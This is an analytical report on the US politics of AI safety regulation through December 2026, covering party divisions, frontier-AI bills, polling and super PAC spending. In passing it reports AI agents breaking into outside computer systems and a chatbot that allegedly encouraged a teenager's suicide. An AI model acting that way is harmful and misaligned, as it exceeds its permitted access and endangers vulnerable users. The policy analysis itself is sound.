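The loudest Republican opposition came from the populist right, the nationalists and religious conservatives who back Trump but distrust large technology companies. Their opponents were the tech right, the investors and founders allied with Trump who favour fast development and light regulation. Steve Bannon, who speaks for the populists on his podcast, *War Room*, told The Wall Street Journal during the moratorium fight that Congress couldn't let "these tech bros" go without regulation for a decade. In September 2026 he appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington that also featured Bernie Sanders, the left-wing Vermont senator.

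Some of the populists' reasons have little to do with catastrophe. Greene objected that the moratorium violated states' rights. Paxton, a former teacher and school counsellor, wants Texas to remain lightly regulated but does not want companies to "beta-test on our kids". Others fear that AI will destroy the jobs of the workers Trump promised to protect.

The religious argument comes closer to AI safety. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, described it to Woolf as the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on *War Room*, considers the attempt to build a mind greater than the human one "among the most blasphemous endeavors". They object to superhuman AI even if it works as its makers intend, whereas a secular safety researcher might accept it once someone had shown how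 to control it. But not all religious conservatives want to stop AI development. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers urged the White House to be cautious but wrote that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly".

In Allen's view, Greene and Blackburn were giving conservatives a different cue from Trump's. That cue had weakened by late 2026. Greene had resigned from Congress in January after falling out with Trump, and Bannon, though he can alarm senators' staff, holds no office and cannot sponsor bills.

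Most of Republican Senator Josh Hawley's AI bills have had a Democratic partner. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal proposed removing AI companies' protection under Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what users post. Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked their attempt to pass the bill without a formal vote. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to children. Hawley also worked with Dick Durbin of Illinois on a bill to make AI developers liable for defective products, and with Mark Warner of Virginia on one to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI.

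In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal also introduced a bill on frontier risk that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. A year later, after reports of AI agents breaking into outside computer systems, they were still asking for a vote and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley presented the bill as building on the Trump administration's work. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "firm it up" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

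### Musk and the right's think tanks

Elon Musk does not fit either side of this Republican split. Woolf puts him among the technology enthusiasts, opposite Bannon, and he runs a frontier AI company. Yet he has warned about AI for more than a decade, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Rivals can fairly point out that a pause in 2023 would have helped his new company catch up. Still, his fear of extinction is much older than his quarrel with "woke" AI, and it is hard to attribute to loyalty to Democrats, given that he was the largest donor to Trump's 2024 campaign.

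Right-of-centre think tanks disagree about what government should do, so a Republican lawmaker can find expert support for almost any position short of a ban. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who criticised Biden's order, insists on preemption, writing in October 2026 that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got "serious about preemption of state AI frontier model regulation". Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the original FRONTIER Act "unusually promising" and approved of how it left states in charge of how people use AI. The more cautious American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* asked whether transparency and accountability were enough to govern frontier risks, and whether preemption left states enough room. The socially conservative Institute for Family Studies opposed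 the moratorium outright.

### Children and superintelligence

Harm to children has united the parties more easily than any other AI issue. In September 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress about their son Adam, who had killed himself at 16. They said a chatbot had encouraged him and offered to write his suicide note, and they are suing its maker, OpenAI. Lawmakers from both parties have since proposed limits on chatbots, including the SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat (Office of Sen. John Curtis' *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*).

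Schiff's other bills suggest how far this agreement extends. In July 2026 he and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed letting AI companies share information about security threats, including foreign rivals who copy a model by training on its answers (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). No Republican joined Schiff when he proposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. One senator's record is a small sample, and the bills differ in cost as well as subject. But his record fits the wider pattern of Republicans readily supporting protection from chatbots or from China but hesitating to let the federal government stop a domestic company from releasing its product.

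Concern about child safety still helps frontier safety indirectly. Hawley and Blumenthal work together on both, and a politician who has heard companies promise to protect teenagers may be slower to trust their promises about bioweapons. But the arguments for protecting children don't automatically carry over to frontier rules, because a chatbot's harm to a child has already happened and has an identifiable victim, while the case for frontier rules depends partly on forecasts.

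The Statement on Superintelligence tried to unite left and right over forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published it in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Obama, and retired admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

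The list shows that people of almost any political persuasion can hold the most demanding version of the AI safety position. It is weak evidence about Congress, because most of the famous signatories would never have to vote on a ban or explain its cost to donors. The two members of Congress who turned the idea into a bill in September 2026 were both on the left: Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat (Irwin 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

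### The Democrats' own divisions

Democratic governors have done as much as any Republican to soften state AI safety laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democrat Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess risks, adopt safeguards and undergo outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Elon Musk supported the bill, but Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

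In his veto message, Newsom accepted that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (quoted in *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025*, 2025), but he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use. State legislators then shifted from liability towards disclosure in bills in California, New York and Michigan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's emergency office, and protects whistleblowers (TechBriefly, *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53*, 2025).

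New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, took a similar course to California's governor. The New York legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Both governors had reason to fear driving business away, because their states have large technology or finance industries. AI safety bills did not become law intact under either governor, which suggests that AI safety is not simply a left-wing cause.

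National Democrats moved closer to supporting AI safety in September 2026. Barack Obama advised them to campaign on AI and to tell voters "Here's our plan for safety", alongside plans for children and for workers who lose their jobs. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for action to slow AI development but gave no details, according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson took the opposite position, so the parties' leaders now disagreed openly about the pace of AI.

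Democrats below the leadership disagree about what they are trying to prevent. In spring 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and hold down electricity prices. Sanders talked at length about human extinction when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and power bills. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* concluded that catastrophic risk was "a very junior partner" in the coalition. An adviser to Sanders had also accused established AI safety groups of "coziness" with AI development.

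Some left-leaning critics reject the idea that AI is an existential risk. Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist turned Silicon Valley critic, told Woolf that a statistical process applied to stored data could not threaten humanity's existence, except by causing mass unemployment and then revolution. He and a safety researcher might support the same restriction on a company for incompatible reasons.

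Business-friendly Democrats want milder versions of the populist proposals, such as pacing advanced AI instead of banning it. Others would first extend California's and New York's disclosure rules nationwide, and another group has adopted the safety movement's demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes a party insider who described "various tribes warring in the dark".

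Jeffries cited Trahan's work with Obernolte as proof that Democrats were acting on AI, but party leaders resented that she had gone over their heads, and many Democrats refused to accept preemption (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* reported that Ted Lieu, a member of the House leadership, had rejected the earlier draft because "there's a lot of issues it does not cover". He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had their own bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

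### Congress in December 2026

Republican leaders have been reluctant to bring AI legislation to a vote. Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police", and John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, did not think any proposal was close to a vote. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some Republicans were less dismissive. Tillis disputed Trump's use of the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write the first rules. In October, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House committee responsible for technology, endorsed a kill switch and parts of the original FRONTIER Act.

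By December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senate Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota was also negotiating a bill with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill is probably the draft that *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described in September, which included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal override of state laws.

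| Proposal | Main mechanism | Effect on state laws | Republican support |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Public risk frameworks and outside audits | Blocks some for three years | Obernolte and two other sponsors |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in force | No formal sponsor; Obernolte still in talks |
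| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Leaves stronger laws in force | None |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies and binding standards | Leaves stronger laws in force | Celeste Maloy of Utah |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Text not public; probably a duty of care and power to block models | Probably overrides them | Thune and Cruz in the negotiations |

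Senior Republicans are working on a bill that would probably override state laws, while the published bills that leave those laws alone have one Republican sponsor in total. Thune's involvement matters more than one House member's sponsorship because he controls the Senate floor until January. But his talks have gone slowly. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a safety bill within a week. A month later, Hashim and Irwin thought Thune and Klobuchar were still a long way from a deal.

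Maloy is an exception because the SAFE AI Act, which she supports, is the toughest of the published proposals. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this power could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Maloy defended it in ordinary conservative terms, saying that companies should show "they've done their homework" and that Utah should keep room for its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

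Other Republicans could use Hawley's argument that Congress should put existing practice into law. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval system effectively formalizes what the Trump administration already does, and the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Democrats will need some Republican votes even after they take control of Congress, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. They will also have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed, because those expire when the new Congress begins in January.

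## What voters think, and what campaign money did

Republican lawmakers who want rules for frontier AI are closer to their party's voters than Trump is. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters in early October 2026, 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats supported stricter government regulation of AI. A third of Republicans thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. In May, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026), only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, and about three in four wanted strict regulations or broad principles.

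People who support AI regulation may not be thinking about catastrophe. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reported that in the October poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity. A candidate who promised to protect jobs could satisfy many of these voters without mentioning frontier models.

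### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the cost

Democrats and Republicans agree most closely on the central aim of AI safety. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC held on 24–28 September. About eight in ten, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

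In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 63% of respondents rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as "moderate" or higher, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The share who thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity was 17% among both Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026).

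The parties are further apart on other questions. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks "very serious".

| Question | Poll | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap in points |
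|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is "almost certain" to destroy humanity | Politico | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| The risk of that is at least moderate | Politico | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Developers should pause AI to reduce risks | Politico | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing "too fast" | AP-NORC | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
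| Government should limit data-centre building | Reuters/Ipsos | 69% | 43% | 26 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Politico sorted people by their 2024 vote and the other pollsters sorted them by party. Still, the partisan gap is mostly narrower when pollsters ask whether AI is dangerous and wider when they ask what the country should give up to be safer. YouGov's question is an exception, perhaps because "AI's risks" can include environmental damage, which concerned Democrats more in AP-NORC's poll.

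Competition with China accounts for some of the disagreement over the downsides of slowing AI development. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries such as China was highly important. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico finding that Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep America's lead, while respondents overall were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind. A Republican can therefore share a safety researcher's fear of AI and still agree with David Sacks that slowing down is too risky.

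The answers also depend heavily on how pollsters describe the downside of safety rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The question did not mention China. But Hashim and colleagues cite another poll in which 60% would slow down even if China got ahead, so mentioning China does not always eliminate majority support.

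Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it. In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The most popular answer is close to what Amodei had proposed that month.

### Whether the gap has grown

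Repeated YouGov polling shows that liberals and conservatives have diverged in their concern about AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%.

Almost all of that change happened among liberals. Conservatives kept worrying when Trump and his allies attacked AI safety, but they did not become more worried during three years in which the models improved enormously. Perhaps Trump's message held their concern down. Or perhaps liberals reacted against an industry whose leaders had appeared beside Trump, in which case he sent a cue to his opponents as well as his supporters.

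Pew Research Center has long asked whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, and the answers moved in the same direction. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in 2021, and by 2025 the parties were about level. Neither series supports the idea that worry about AI began on the left.

It is unclear from the polls whether Trump's September posts made Republicans less likely to say AI is moving too fast. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that it was. Three weeks later, the figures for a similar question were 71% and 66% (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC found a gap of about 25 points between the parties less than two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax. But AP-NORC and YouGov recruit respondents differently, and changing pollsters can easily move a result by several points. The same pollster would have to find the same fall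 among Republicans before anyone could attribute it to Trump.

Experiments on other issues suggest that Trump could change Republican voters' views on AI. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some randomly chosen respondents that Trump held the liberal position on a policy, and others that he held the conservative one. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they heard was his, especially if they knew little about politics. Many voters have no settled view of frontier AI, so they may be easy to sway on this issue too. But people who fear losing their jobs to AI have a reason to worry that does not depend on what politicians say.

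### Which party voters trust

Most polls don't find that voters who want more AI safety trust Democrats to handle AI, as they presumably would if they saw it as a Democratic cause. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a September New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, a lead within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Views differed widely by age, with Republicans 15 points ahead among voters aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30.

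In April, Democrats had led by 51% to 46% in a Fox News poll, also within the margin of error (Fox News, *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 2026). Many people trust neither party, which these near-ties don't show. In a March NBC News poll that let voters reject both parties, 33% said neither was good at dealing with AI, while 20% chose Republicans and 19% chose Democrats, according to The Greek Courier (2026). About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party, and only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side was better equipped.

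Trump polls worse on AI than his party does. In the same AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of these people would probably disapprove of Trump on any subject, and their disapproval has not yet led them to trust Democrats on AI.

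### Polls paid for by advocates

Groups that campaign for AI rules publish polls too, and their wording can push people towards worry. In September 2025 the progressive group Demand Progress asked whether AI could soon be used dangerously, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". In the group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% answered yes. Respondents who had never thought about these dangers would have learned of them from the question. Sponsors can also choose which results to publish.

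Such wording inflates overall concern more than it distorts the difference between parties, since both parties' supporters read the same words. Sample size is often the bigger problem for measuring party differences. The AI Policy Institute, another such group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, including 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). With groups that small, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points, so the poll can detect only a large partisan split.

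The main finding does not depend on these groups. Universities, news organisations and commercial pollsters have asked different questions and all found broad worry about AI and broad support for rules on it.

### The two super PAC networks

AI companies and their investors put large sums into the 2026 elections through groups that support candidates from both parties. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate it with candidates' campaigns. Politico found in May that many Americans were uneasy about the AI and cryptocurrency industries behind this kind of spending, so the support could hurt the candidates who received it.

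Leading the Future, the larger of two rival networks, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It wants one national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Its Think Big arm supports Democrats, and its American Mission arm supports Republicans.

Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart of Utah and Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma, set up Public First to oppose it. (The London firm that ran Politico's September poll has the same name but is a different organisation.) Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal preemption that would leave AI companies with few rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm in February 2026. The network's Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and its Defending Our Values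 PAC supports Republicans. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, was one of the first Republicans it promoted.

Some of the tech right's money went to Democrats and some of Anthropic's went to conservatives, so neither network looks like an extension of a party. Both sets of donors evidently expected to need votes from both parties.

Published totals for this spending differ because they count different things. Leading the Future's $100 million was the amount donors had promised at the start, not the amount it had received or spent on advertisements. Adding up a network's committees can count a dollar twice if the parent group passes it to a party arm. Non-profits such as the one Anthropic funded can also pay for some issue advertising that never appears in federal election spending records. Broader totals for "the AI industry" may include Meta, which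 has its own super PACs for state races.

### The New York primary

The networks opposed each other most directly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future named Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, as its first target and spent millions of dollars against him. Public First's Democratic arm paid for advertisements supporting him.

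Leading the Future mostly attacked him over his former job at Palantir, a data-analysis company that has worked for the immigration authorities. For Democratic voters in Manhattan in Trump's second term, that was more damaging than writing an AI safety law. This suggests that the network did not expect to win by defending light regulation.

Bores lost to a candidate who also had an AI safety platform, so Democratic voters did not reject AI safety, and the industry did not get an opponent of regulation in his place. But the spending may still have served its purpose, because state legislators considering a similar bill now know that sponsoring it could attract millions of dollars in attack ads on any subject that polls badly for them.

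### The November elections

The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 congressional elections can be explained without AI, although many of their candidates had called for AI rules. In the New York Times/Siena poll two months before the election, Democrats led on every issue except AI. Their leads included 7 points on the economy and 8 on the cost of living, the issues voters care about most.

Few voters ranked AI high among their concerns. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported an early-summer survey of 3,008 registered voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. September's warnings probably raised that 6% figure, but Hashim and colleagues reported that AI still ranked 22nd among voters' concerns that month, roughly level with crime.

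Data centres may have mattered more in particular places. The journalist Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026), argued that fear of AI and opposition to data centres are "two distinct channels of opposition". In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), from a survey early in the year, 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area, though Marshall saw little difference between the parties on either issue. Counting opposition to data centres as support for AI safety would make AI safety look more Democratic than it is.

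Candidates' behaviour before the election is better evidence than the results. Hashim and colleagues found Republicans in close races moving away from Trump. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine wanted to balance AI's promise with its risks. In Colorado, a Trump-funded committee attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. These campaigns had good reason to study their voters, and they concluded that enthusiasm for AI was a weakness even for Republicans.

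### Would a party label help or harm?

People who want AI rules disagree about whether to welcome Democrats as their champions. Those who fear the issue will become partisan often point to climate change. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, proposed a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions. Climate change later became a test of party loyalty, and few Republican politicians could support such a plan without risking their careers. If the same happens to AI safety, Republicans who now support testing may come to see it as a Democratic cause.

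The journalist Garrison Lovely argued the opposite in November 2026, that partisan champions help a popular cause. There is a good case for this view. Most voters already favour stricter rules, but the issue hardly affects how they vote, and a party that campaigned on AI could change that. Its opponents would then have to defend an unpopular position or move towards the popular one, as Rogers did. Waiting for both parties to agree may also fail, since Republican leaders have kept AI bills off the floor.

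Climate policy offers some support for both sides. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes, which they could not have done if they had insisted on Republican support. Three years later Republicans cut back much of it in the One Big Beautiful Bill. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI even sooner after it was signed.

But although Democrats can make AI safety a more prominent issue by themselves, passing AI safety legislation depends more on Republican votes than climate spending did. Democrats could pass the 2022 climate law through budget reconciliation because it consisted largely of taxes and subsidies. A law requiring companies to test their models or get approval before releasing them would probably not qualify. It would need 60 votes in the Senate and, until January 2029, either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes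 to override his veto.
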